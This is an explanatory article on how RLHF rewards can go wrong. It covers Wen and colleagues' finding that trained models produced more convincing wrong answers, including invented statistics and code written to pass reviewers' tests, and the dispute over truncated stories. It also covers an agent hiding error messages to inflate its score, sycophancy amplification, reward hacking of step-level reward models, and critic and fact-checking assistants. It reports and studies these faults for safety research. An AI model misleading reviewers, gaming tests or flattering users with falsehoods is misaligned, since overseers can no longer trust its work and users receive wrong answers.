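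After RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. One argument cited made-up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the reviewer gave those statistics as the reason for agreeing. Wrong programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the reviewers' own tests. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full tests, compared with 58.3% for the program written before RLHF.

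As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness. Accuracy improved, and false positives rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. On the reading task, part of this difference came from weak explanations that left reviewers unsure, and being unsure counted as rejecting the answer. The control on the programming task is more informative, because reviewers there became more confident and their confidence matched the facts better.

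A detector that reads a model's internal activity was little better than guessing at finding flawed code from the models in this study. The same kind of detector had been almost perfect on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to produce flawed code.

### The missing stories

Wen and colleagues presented their results as a consequence of ordinary RLHF. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a 2026 post by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, challenges that claim. It appeared in the blog track of ICLR, the machine learning conference that had published the original paper. The three researchers had planned to extend the work, and with the general reward model they reproduced its main training result, in which the training reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But they noticed that the trained model gave the same letter, either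 A or B, about 98% of the time.

A likely reason is that the training code cut each story to fit a limit of 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it judged that they did not for about 86% to 88% of the questions. A model that answers the remaining 12% to 14% correctly and guesses the others will score about 56% or 57%. Correctness on the reading task therefore had very little room to improve, whatever the reward.

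The reward model had even less information, because it received the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument but not the story. It could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. Chandna and colleagues consider both problems major bugs that a developer would want to fix before training a real product.

They then gave the policy and the reward model the full stories, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, and had the policy write its reasoning before its answer. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% as the training reward increased. Some of the improvement may have come from the policy learning the required format. One training curve starts at 36%, below chance for a question with two options, and the team reports that incomplete answers were a problem early in training.

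To separate the causes, they put both faults back but kept the newer model and the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains most of the lost improvement. However, accuracy no longer fell as the training reward rose, even with both faults present. This conflicts with the post's claim that the faults were entirely responsible for the original pattern. The newer model or the new prompt must have helped remove it.

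The test also used a narrower definition of failure than the original study. Chandna and colleagues looked for reward rising while accuracy fell, whereas Wen and colleagues' main finding was that human approval rose while correctness stayed about the same. A model whose accuracy stays near chance but which learns to argue better would still fit Wen and colleagues' finding, and only human reviewers could show whether it had learned to do so.

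### The reply and what survives

The original authors replied that they had limited the information on purpose, because real reviewers often cannot read a long source in the time they have. They added that reviewers in earlier studies had not seen the whole story either. They also argued that common training software shortens texts, and that companies with less computing power than the leading labs may have to do the same. They still describe the effect as unintended, though they accept that people could disagree about what counts as unintended.

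Chandna and colleagues answer that the reviewers in the earlier work had other ways to check an argument, which this reward model lacked. They also say that the paper never mentions the missing information. That is not quite right, because an appendix table in the 2024 preprint lists the reward model's inputs, and no passage is among them. But the table is easy to overlook and does not show that the code shortened the policy's stories.

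The limited-information defence is stronger for the reward model than for the policy. A reward model trained on hurried judgements may well reward arguments that nobody checked, but a company that wants correct answers about a document has good reason to let the policy read it.

The re-examination covered only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, the programming experiment or the reading experiment with the task-specific reward model. Chandna and colleagues expect the task-specific reward model to have the same problem because it never saw the stories either. In the programming task, they found that a limit of 384 tokens cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. The same limit applied to the model's programs, which may have encouraged dense code that was harder to review. They would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

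The human measurements remain valid for the models that Wen and colleagues trained. Reviewers, who could see the passages when the reward model could not, accepted more of those models' wrong answers. The study therefore shows that RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing when the reward cannot distinguish right from wrong. It does not show how often this happens when the policy and the reward model have the information they need. The increases of 18 to 24 percentage points are not estimates for commercial models, and both sides used models that are small and old by 2026 standards.

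The programming result is better evidence about ordinary RLHF because the reward had a realistic weakness, too few tests, and most of the problem descriptions were complete. But the experiment used only one small model and ten students, and nobody has yet repeated it without the length limits.

### Reviewers who see only part of the work

A reward model that isn't shown the story is an extreme example, but reviewers often judge a result without seeing everything that produced it, especially when an AI agent reports back after a long task. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) analyses this situation mathematically and identifies two kinds of failure, deceptive inflation and overjustification.

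Suppose an agent has an hour to copy 100 files to a backup disk. The reviewer cannot see the disk and must use the agent's report to estimate how many files it copied.

| What the agent does | Files copied | Reviewer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Copies files and shows the usual error messages | 95 | 85 |
| Copies files less carefully and hides the error messages | 90 | 100 |
| Spends some of the hour writing a detailed log | 92 | 92 |

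The first agent does the best work but gets the lowest score, because the error messages make the reviewer underestimate it. Hiding the messages is deceptive inflation, because it makes the reviewer overestimate the work. Writing the log is overjustification, in which the agent gives up some performance to correct an underestimate. Someone who needs to know what happened may find the log worth three files, but if the aim is only to copy files, writing it wastes time.

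These two failures cover every case in which the highest-scoring policy is not the best one. On average,

estimated reward = true reward + overestimate − underestimate.

If a policy does worse work than the best policy but gets at least as high a score, it must have a larger overestimate, a smaller underestimate, or both. The policy can learn to hide the messages without any intention to deceive, because a few tries that raise the score are enough for reinforcement learning to make the behaviour more likely.

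Collecting more labels would not help, because every reviewer sees the same clean report. An engineer who knew that reviewers assume a backup succeeded when the report mentions no problems could sometimes correct for it. But if a perfect backup and a careless one produce identical reports, no correction can distinguish them, and someone has to check the disk.

The paper is theoretical. Its author contribution notes mention early experimental evidence that RLHF with partial information can lead to deception, but the paper does not include those experiments.

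### Agreeing with the user

Sometimes the prompt reveals which wrong answer will please the user. A user might write, "Century years are never leap years, so how many days did February have in 2000?" The correct answer, 29, contradicts the user's claim, so a sycophantic model outputs 28 instead.

Sharma and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in several commercial assistants. They also examined existing preference data, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that they found people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. That alone does not prove that people reward falsehoods, because users are often right and an accurate answer then agrees with them. The preference is harmful when the user is wrong.

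Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study exactly those cases. They start from the formula for the best RLHF policy and ask when training makes agreement with a false belief more common. If the original policy agrees with a share *p* of such beliefs, training changes that share by

*p*(1 − *p*) × (*m*₁ − *m*₀)/*Z*,

where *m*₁ is the average of exp(reward/*β*) over answers that agree, *m*₀ is the same average over answers that correct the user, *β* is the strength of the KL penalty and *Z* is the average over all answers. Sycophancy increases exactly when *m*₁ is greater than *m*₀.

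Suppose reviewers share the user's mistake and so prefer the answer 28 to 29 in 60% of comparisons. The reward gap is then 0.41, as in the earlier leap-year example. The table shows how often the policy agrees with the user after training.

| Agreement before training | After training, *β* = 1 | After training, *β* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 94% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 37% |

With a weak KL penalty, a modest preference among reviewers for agreement makes the model agree with users almost every time. Shapira and colleagues point out that training has almost no effect when the original policy is sure of the facts, because *p*(1 − *p*) is then close to zero. The bottom row shows that the policy has to be very sure, since strong optimisation can amplify sycophancy even if only one answer in a hundred is sycophantic at the start.

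Training may increase sycophancy even when the reward model prefers corrections on average. Suppose corrections always score 1, while 99% of sycophantic answers score 0 and the other 1%, which are unusually charming, score 3. With *β* at 1, *m*₀ is 2.7 and *m*₁ is only 1.2, so training reduces sycophancy. With *β* at 0.2, *m*₀ is about 150 and *m*₁ is over 30,000, so training makes nearly every answer sycophantic. An engineer who tested the reward model on typical answers would not predict this.

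Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreeing with a false belief, just large enough to stop sycophancy increasing. In the leap-year example, a penalty of 0.41 would cancel the reviewers' bias and leave agreement at 20%. They prove that, of all the policies that do not increase sycophancy, the resulting one is closest to the ordinary RLHF policy. The difficulty is that someone or something has to recognise the false belief, because if the penalty also applied when users were right, the model would learn to contradict them.

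In the researchers' experiments, reward models often favoured agreement, and the policy's behaviour shifted in every set-up. The researchers had added bias to the preference data in some set-ups, so the results are better evidence for the mechanism than for how common it is in commercial training.

### Users' thumbs and paid reviewers

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering, and withdrew it within days. In an account cited by Shapira and colleagues, OpenAI attributed the flattery to putting too much weight on short-term preference signals, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

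Adding a second reward signal can reverse the effect of one that was working. Suppose the main reward favours correcting a user's mistake over agreeing with it by 0.3 points, while a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings favours agreeing by 0.4. If the ratings are given half weight, the combined reward still favours correction by 0.1. At full weight, it favours agreement by 0.1, and the policy will move towards flattery even though the main reward hasn't changed.

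Users and paid reviewers make different mistakes. A user who holds a false belief may not recognise that a correction is right, and may also be annoyed by it. A paid reviewer has no stake in the user's opinion but may still reward agreement because it seems polite. A developer can also retrain paid reviewers or ask them for sources, which isn't possible with millions of users giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

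Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has produced misleading behaviour in real products, but doubt that Wen and colleagues' experiment shows much about training on paid reviewers' judgements. But the experiment included both kinds of feedback. The general reward model was trained on judgements from Chatbot Arena users, who rated answers to their own questions. The task-specific one was trained on judgements from evaluators whom researchers had asked to do their best, with no time limit. Chandna and colleagues reran only the version of the reading experiment based on users' feedback, so the version closest to paid review is still untested with the full stories.

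## Labels that show where an error lies

A reviewer who finds a mistake usually knows where it is, but marking the whole answer "bad" does not record the location. Some developers therefore ask reviewers to mark the first wrong step, highlight the false sentence or write a correction. These labels give more information about each mistake a reviewer notices, but whether they help reviewers notice more mistakes is much less certain.

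### One bad mark for ten steps

Suppose a model attempts a problem in ten steps and makes a mistake at step seven. If the solution gets a reward of −1, a policy-gradient update makes every step less likely, including the first six, which were correct. This is an example of the credit assignment problem, the problem of working out which parts of an output led to its reward.

With enough solutions, labels on whole solutions can help show which step is wrong. Suppose the model gets step seven wrong half the time and makes no other mistakes, and each right solution earns +1 and each wrong one −1. Step three appears in every solution, so its rewards tend to cancel out, while the wrong version of step seven always gets −1. After 10 solutions, the wrong step's total will be about −5, but chance alone will typically leave step three's total about 3 away from zero. After 1,000 solutions, the figures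 are about −500 and 32, which makes the wrong step easy to identify.

If a label gives the position of the error, one labelled solution is enough to tell the two steps apart. Steps after the error are harder to label, because a calculation can be valid and still start from a wrong number. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) therefore labels the solution up to each step, instead of each step alone. Once an error appears, the solution counts as wrong at every later step too, so a reviewer only has to find the first error. A ten-step solution then has eleven possible labels, including "no error", instead of the two that a good/bad mark allows.

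Labels that show where an error lies help most on hard problems. If only one solution in 100 reaches the right answer, grading by the final answer alone gives the other 99 the same "bad" mark, whether they failed at step two or step nine.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

More data does not help when wrong reasoning leads to the right answer. For example, a model may say that 1900 was not a leap year because century years never are, which is the right answer based on a false rule. If 1700, 1800, 1900 and 2000 come up equally often in the training questions, checking only the final answer rewards this rule three times out of four. A reviewer who labels each step and knows the rule is false can penalise it every time.

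Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) give a real example in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Their model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It correctly found that he uses six a day, but then stated that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied six by two to get the right answer, 12.

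### Two experiments on mathematics

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter model on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Reviewers saw each problem, a correct solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect or if the model would have to undo it to reach the right answer. The researchers discarded about 20% of the data because reviewers disagreed too often or the problem was ambiguous. The remaining 1,560 solutions provided 9,856 step labels.

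They used these labels to train a step-level reward model, usually called a process reward model. They also trained a whole-answer reward model, using only whether each solution's final answer was correct. In the table, the first two systems chose among 96 solutions by majority vote, and the other two used a reward model to choose. The last column shows what share of the solutions with the right final answer contained a wrong step.

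| Training and selection | Wrong final answer | Right answer, wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers, majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions, majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, whole-answer reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, step-level reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on final answers alone produced nearly as many right answers as imitating complete human solutions, but the reasoning behind those answers was wrong much more often. When a reward model selected the solutions, step labels reduced reasoning errors only slightly, from 4.4% to 3.5%. Reviewers checked 200 solutions from each system, so that difference is about two solutions.

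The whole-answer reward model did well because it had partly learned to recognise good steps. Its predictions agreed with the step labels 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the final answer internally. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where wrong reasoning may lead to a highly rated result more often. It may not always hold within mathematics either. In two case studies in *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), a whole-answer reward model's scores fluctuated from step to step and matched the steps' correctness poorly.

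The system also used scores from the step-level reward model to abstain from some problems. When it skipped the 30% with the lowest scores, its error rate on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%.

About six months later, OpenAI reached a more favourable conclusion about step labels. Its *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) describes rewarding each correct step instead of only the final answer. The researchers collected 800,000 human step labels on competition problems from MATH, about 80 times as many labels as DeepMind collected. Step labels worked significantly better than final-answer labels, and the model trained on step labels solved 78% of a representative sample of test problems.

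The two studies differ more in the size of the benefit than in its direction, since DeepMind's step-level model was also slightly ahead. Competition problems are harder, so a final answer probably gives less information about where a solution failed. DeepMind also had so few step labels that it started its step-level reward model from the whole-answer one and adjusted it gently, which would tend to keep the two similar. Comparing the studies cannot show whether difficulty or the number of labels mattered more, because they differed in both.

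Both results are now dated. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model mainly on penalties, without any step labels, and it solved 94% of MATH problems in one attempt.

### Step-level reward models since 2025

Researchers still build step-level reward models and have extended them beyond mathematics. *BioPRM* (2026) judges each step of a biology laboratory protocol and predicts the type of error. *PRO-Step* (2026) covers questions that a model answers by searching for information, where a step can fail because it does not follow from earlier steps or because the retrieved passages do not support it.

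Many of the labels no longer come from people. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reported over 1.5 million step labels made without human reviewers. In the usual method, a model finishes a partial solution many times. If 8 of 16 attempts succeed from the end of step six but none succeed from the end of step seven, then step seven is probably wrong. A search that halves the remaining steps each time can find the first error among ten steps in at most four rounds. These labels still have some of the weakness of checking only final answers, because a wrong step will look right if the model often recovers from it or if faulty reasoning still produces the right answer.

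ProcessBench, a common test of step-level checking, asks a model to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. Its score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on wrong solutions and the accuracy on right ones. A checker that finds half of the first errors and clears 90% of correct solutions scores

2 × 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 + 0.9) = 64%.

A checker that approves everything scores zero. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) explains that a checker can accept a solution with an error, reject a correct one, or detect that a solution is wrong but mark the wrong step. Marking the wrong step would not affect a label for the whole answer, but when labels show where the error lies, it would make training penalise correct reasoning.

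In the test's original 2024 results, step-level reward models typically failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), they also did worse than general language models simply prompted to criticise each step.

More recent results suggest that good step labels are still valuable. In tests reported in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had trained on a large additional set of step labels, scored highest overall. A model trained on rough automatic substitutes for these labels scored very low. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a method that needs no step labels. It uses a language model's existing ability to judge solutions to train a dedicated step-level model. The resulting model is likely to struggle with mistakes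 that the original language model cannot recognise.

DeepSeek abandoned step-level reward models early in its work on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises DeepSeek's reasons. The company found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. It also concluded that scoring steps with a model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", where the policy learns to exploit flaws in the scores. Retraining the reward model to fix those flaws would have complicated the whole process.

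If each approved step earned one point, a policy could earn five more points by adding five true but useless steps. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies can exploit systematic flaws in step-level reward models, although it accepts that these models help with credit assignment. The risk is not unique to step labels, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also reports reward hacking with a learned reward model for helpfulness. For the first version of its reasoning model, DeepSeek used fixed rules that checked the answer and its format. These rules did not solve the credit assignment problem, but they avoided a learned reward that the policy could exploit.

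Developers can also combine rewards for individual steps with a reward for the final answer. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), training on step rewards alone often produced reasoning that looked plausible at each point but contradicted itself overall. Combining the two kinds of reward led to fewer catastrophic errors. The study used GPT-4o to classify the errors. Its model had only 0.5 billion parameters, and much larger models might behave differently.

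### Marking the false sentence

A reviewer can still highlight the wrong words in an answer that is not a series of calculations, as most are not. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, tested this on questions that a model answered from Wikipedia passages. Reviewers highlighted irrelevant or repetitive text and statements that the passages contradicted or did not support. They also noted important information that the answer left out.

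The researchers trained three reward models on these labels, one for each kind of fault. In one of their examples, the question is whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The model's answer first claims, falsely, that it takes longer, then correctly explains that water boils at a lower temperature there. A reward model trained on preferences gives the whole answer a single score of −0.35. With separate rewards, both sentences get +0.3 for relevance, but the false one gets −0.5 for accuracy and the true one gets +0.5. Training can then discourage the false sentence without discouraging the correct explanation.

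The researchers collected labels for 2,853 training answers and 500 development answers. They used these labels to train T5-large, a small and now very old model. They also asked the same reviewers for ordinary preferences and trained another copy on those preferences.

| Training | Sentences with no predicted factual error |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 74.9% |
| Demonstrations and preferences | 78.1% |
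| Demonstrations and located errors | 81.6% |

The table is biased towards the located labels, because the accuracy reward model that produced its figures also supplied part of the reward in that training. The reward model was also not very accurate. It classified 77.8% of sentences correctly, but a model that never reported an error would have scored about 68% on similar data, since about 68% of the sentences in the training data contained no factual error. Human reviewers who checked answers to 200 test questions also found the fewest factual errors after training on located labels. Their overall ratings were closer, with these answers rated better than the preference-trained model's in 30.5% of cases, worse in 24.5%, and tied in the rest.

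Separate rewards also reveal conflicts that a single preference hides. When Wu and colleagues removed the accuracy reward, the model answered more directly, ignored the passages and made up more facts. When they removed the relevance reward instead, answers became about 76% longer, because the model copied large parts of the passages.

### Correcting the answer by hand

Highlighting a mistake doesn't show how to correct it. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked reviewers to rewrite the false parts of a model's answers about images. The researchers then paired each corrected answer, labelled as chosen, with the original, labelled as rejected. Since the reviewers changed only the mistakes, the two answers had nearly the same length, tone and level of detail, so the model could learn little from the pair except the corrections.

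The researchers collected about 1,400 corrected answers, with an average of 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected passages each. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, such as a person who was not in the picture, and 20% concerned positions. They trained on the pairs with a form of DPO that gave each corrected token five times the weight of an unchanged one. If 8 of an answer's 64 tokens are corrections, their share of the total weight rises from 12.5% to

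5 × 8 / (56 + 5 × 8) = 42%.

People then checked the model's responses to 146 image questions. The share with any fabrication fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, and the share with a made-up object fell from 33.6% to 21.9%. The 34.8% reduction in the paper's abstract is the relative fall in made-up objects only.

The corrections account for only about half of the fall in overall fabrication. Yu and colleagues had also trained the model on an existing set of questions and answers about images, and this alone reduced the rate to 65.1%. That training did not reduce made-up objects, so the corrections seem to explain the fall in those. The extra weight on corrected words mattered little, since ordinary DPO on the same pairs reached 57.5%, a difference of about three answers.

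The model trained on 200 corrected answers fabricated about as often as one trained on roughly ten times as many ordinary preference labels. This is encouraging, but the preference labels came from another project, so the type of label was not the only difference.

Small corrections may also have kept the chosen answers within the model's abilities. When the researchers trained the finished model on 1,200 richer descriptions written by GPT-4V, its fabrication rate rose from 55.5% to 75.3%. The model learned to describe more detail than it could reliably detect, much as Lin and colleagues' model learned to write biographies with facts it did not have. Reviewers could cause the same problem by adding new details when they correct an answer.

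Making the two halves so similar may also carry a risk. Razin and colleagues found that DPO can make both answers less likely when the model represents them similarly. The fall in fabrication suggests that this did not cancel the benefit here, but it could in other experiments.

### The cost of locating an error

Wu and colleagues report that reviewers took about six minutes per question to locate errors, the same as to give preferences, and conclude that locating errors costs no more. But in those six minutes, reviewers giving preferences compared four answers, producing six pairs, while reviewers locating errors marked and corrected one answer. Locating and correcting errors therefore took about four times as long per answer. Writing a complete answer as a demonstration took about 15 minutes, longer than correcting an existing one.

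The work also needs careful people. Wu and colleagues accepted 15 reviewers after examining about 70 trial submissions, but the reviewers still often disagreed about where an error began and ended. They agreed 92% of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual error, so the researchers trained the reward model on whole sentences. That percentage is high partly because most sentences contained no such error.

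Judging a step can take more expertise than judging a result. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip design, where anyone can measure the finished chip's power use but only a specialist can judge each design decision. They limited their study to one set of school problems because finding qualified reviewers was expensive.

Having to locate an error might make reviewers read more carefully, but there is little evidence for this. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024), people checked an AI system's data analysis one step at a time. One participant reported "more reflecting from my side", while another felt less need to validate the result after inspecting each step. These are participants' impressions and don't measure how many errors they caught.

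Reviewers still make mistakes when they check solutions step by step. Two reviewers judged each of the DeepMind test solutions. For the model trained only on final answers, at least one reviewer marked a step as wrong in 31.7% of the solutions with right answers, but both did so in only 7.9%. When only one did, either that reviewer had raised a false alarm or the other had missed a mistake, even though both could see a correct solution.

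Researchers could test whether marking the location of errors helps people notice them by inserting known mistakes into answers and giving two groups of reviewers the same time to check the answers. One group would mark each answer good or bad, and the other would also mark where any error was. If both groups rejected the same share of wrong answers, the more detailed labels would give a better record of the errors reviewers noticed but would not help them notice more.

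The type of label also affects what happens when reviewers miss a mistake. If a reviewer approves a wrong step, a step-level reward model learns to reward it, even when an automatic check would have shown that the final answer was wrong. If a reviewer correcting an answer overlooks a false sentence, the sentence appears in both halves of the preference pair. Its effect on DPO then largely cancels out, so training does little to remove or reinforce the mistake.

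## AI assistance for reviewers and automatic checks

A reviewer who would never find a mistake alone may recognise it once someone points it out. Few people think of testing a leap-year rule on the year 2000, but the test takes only a minute once someone suggests it. Developers have therefore trained language models to point out possible mistakes to reviewers. They also use models and ordinary programs to judge answers without a human reviewer, which is cheaper but introduces new errors.

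### Early critiques of summaries

In an early experiment, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries. Some reviewers saw eight critiques of each summary and others saw none. According to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), the reviewers with critiques found 50% more flaws in model-written summaries. In other summaries, a person had deliberately added a subtle but important flaw, which reviewers spotted 27% of the time without critiques and 45% with them.

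These models are now old, and people needed only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary. The models were also better at detecting that their own answers were flawed than at describing the flaws, and the gap did not appear to shrink in larger models. A critique can therefore leave out a problem that the same model would have caught if asked only to mark the answer good or bad.

### Training CriticGPT on planted bugs

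McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to programming. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a GPT-4 model that read a request and a program, quoted suspicious lines and commented on each. They trained it with RLHF, using reviewers' comparisons of critiques.

To compare two critiques, a reviewer has to know whether the program has the faults they describe, so the researchers paid reviewers to add the bugs themselves. A reviewer edited a program that ChatGPT had written, then described the new bug as if they had just found it. In one example, the original program made a list of separate empty lists. The edited version repeated a single empty list, so changing one entry would change them all. The same reviewer then compared critiques of the edited program and could easily see which ones mentioned the bug.

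To keep the bugs subtle, McAleese and colleagues asked reviewers to check that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts, though they did not strictly enforce this. Critics trained only on unedited programs did much worse in an automated evaluation. The researchers suspect that reviewers disagreed too often when they had no known bug to look for.

### What people and the model caught

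The human reviewers came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program, and could run the code and consult manuals. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT with a suitable prompt still caught far more of the planted bugs than the reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to the reviewers' shorter critiques, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

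In another condition, reviewers started from a critique that CriticGPT had written. They often deleted its comments and less often added new ones. The paper charts the shares of bugs found and invented but doesn't give exact figures, so the table shows only their order. The last column covers bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself and that a reviewer had already caught.

| Author of the critique | Real bugs found | Invented bugs and trivial complaints | Preferred to an unaided reviewer's critique |
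|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | Fewest | Fewest | – |
| CriticGPT alone | More | Most | 62.8% |
| Reviewer with CriticGPT | About as many as CriticGPT alone | In between | 60.4% |

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reported that people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". That figure measures how often another reviewer preferred their critique, not how often they reached the right verdict. By the same measure, people with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone, though they did remove some of its false alarms.

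A critique with more comments is more likely to include the real bug, and also more likely to include an invented one. The researchers controlled this trade-off by generating 28 critiques of each program and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + bonus × number of comments.

Suppose a critique with two comments scores 3.0 and one with five scores 2.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the shorter critique wins by 3.2 to 2.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the longer one wins by 3.9 to 3.6. McAleese and colleagues do not know which bonus produces the best training data, because finding out would mean collecting labels and training a policy separately for each one.

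Reviewers sometimes believe a critic's invented bugs and mislabel a correct program. If several reviewers read the same critique, they may all accept the same invented bug, and a majority vote will not correct the label. This is one reason to treat a shared critic with some of the caution that led OpenAI to ban reviewers from using chatbots on some projects. A developer can at least record what its own critic wrote and what the reviewer changed, though.

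### Whether the labels improved

McAleese and colleagues also tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve programming. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a reviewer looked at the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers who worked without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

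The critic helped to find labels worth rechecking, but the two percentages cover different sets of answers, because the 24% includes only answers that the critic had picked out. A second reviewer might have rated more than 6% of those answers poorly even without seeing the critique, and some reviewers who did see it may have believed it when it was wrong.

In a more direct test, critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly improve reviewers' accuracy. The reviewers saw pairs of solutions to difficult competition problems, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to choose the correct one without running the code. The researchers think the critiques may have failed to help because the solutions came from sampling the model many times, while the critic had only one attempt at finding each flaw. RLHF also searches through many outputs for ones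 that score well, so the errors that remain after training may be more like the flaws in these solutions than like the planted bugs.

This was the only experiment in the study that compared reviewers' choices with a known right answer. The researchers did not train a policy on labels from assisted reviewers. They assumed that catching more bugs would improve the policy, but acknowledged that a critic's consistent biases could make it worse.

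### Code checking after CriticGPT

In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe a later OpenAI system and say that the CriticGPT research was not suitable for practical use. CriticGPT was given only a short program, while the newer checker, which OpenAI trained as part of GPT-5-Codex, can read the whole codebase and run code. In October 2025 the newer checker was checking more than 100,000 proposed changes a day for outside users.

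Its designers wanted each comment to be worth a programmer's time:

expected value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a comment takes 5 minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another 10. If fixing the bug now would save an hour, the comment is worth making when its chance of being right is above 21%. If fixing it would save only 10 minutes, that chance has to be above 75%. OpenAI accepted that the checker would miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers ignore a tool that is often wrong.

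When training models to write code, OpenAI instead uses automatic checks meant to catch as many mistakes as possible. Trębacz and colleagues consider over-sensitive checks acceptable here. As in the earlier example of false alarms, over-sensitivity does more harm as the policy improves.

The checker commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's Codex. Authors changed their code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. Neither rate measures accuracy, since an author may ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one.

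The same underlying model writes and checks the code, so it could miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. When Trębacz and colleagues gave the checker less and less time to reason, the number of known bugs it found fell faster for model-written code than for human-written code. This is consistent with shared blind spots, but the bugs in model-written code may have been harder to find. The test also included only bugs that people had already identified, so it could not measure how often the model misses bugs that people also miss.

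### Dividing facts between people and a model

A developer can also let a model decide the cases it handles well and send the rest to people. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. Careful reviewers had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The study compared an AI fact-checker with reviewers from Prolific who were not selected for fact-checking skill.

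The fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining outputs that agreed with that verdict as the fact-checker's confidence.

The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual reviewers and 80.6% for a majority vote of reviewers. (A reviewer who answered "can't confidently assess" counted as wrong.) But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the fact-checker was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the reviewers' majority vote. Using the reviewers' verdicts for those sentences and the fact-checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

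The gain is small because people decided only about 15% of the cases:

280/1,918 × (71.3% − 60.5%) = 1.6 percentage points.

When reviewers could see the fact-checker's search results and quotations, their majority verdict on these sentences was right 84.5% of the time, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Based on the published figures, about 125 of the roughly 168 remaining errors were the model's own confident mistakes, which no reviewer checked. Because the method does not catch such mistakes, it needs a well-calibrated model. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure its benefit, so it might work less well on new ones.

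### Showing evidence or showing a verdict

Jain and colleagues tested nine versions of the assistant, each with different reviewers, against no assistance. Only one version significantly improved individual reviewers' accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences. It showed search results and word-for-word quotations but left out the model's reasoning and verdict.

When the model's hidden verdict was right, this evidence raised reviewers' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 61.5% without the evidence and 64.0% with it, which is not a significant difference. A quotation can be relevant even if the model drew the wrong conclusion from it.

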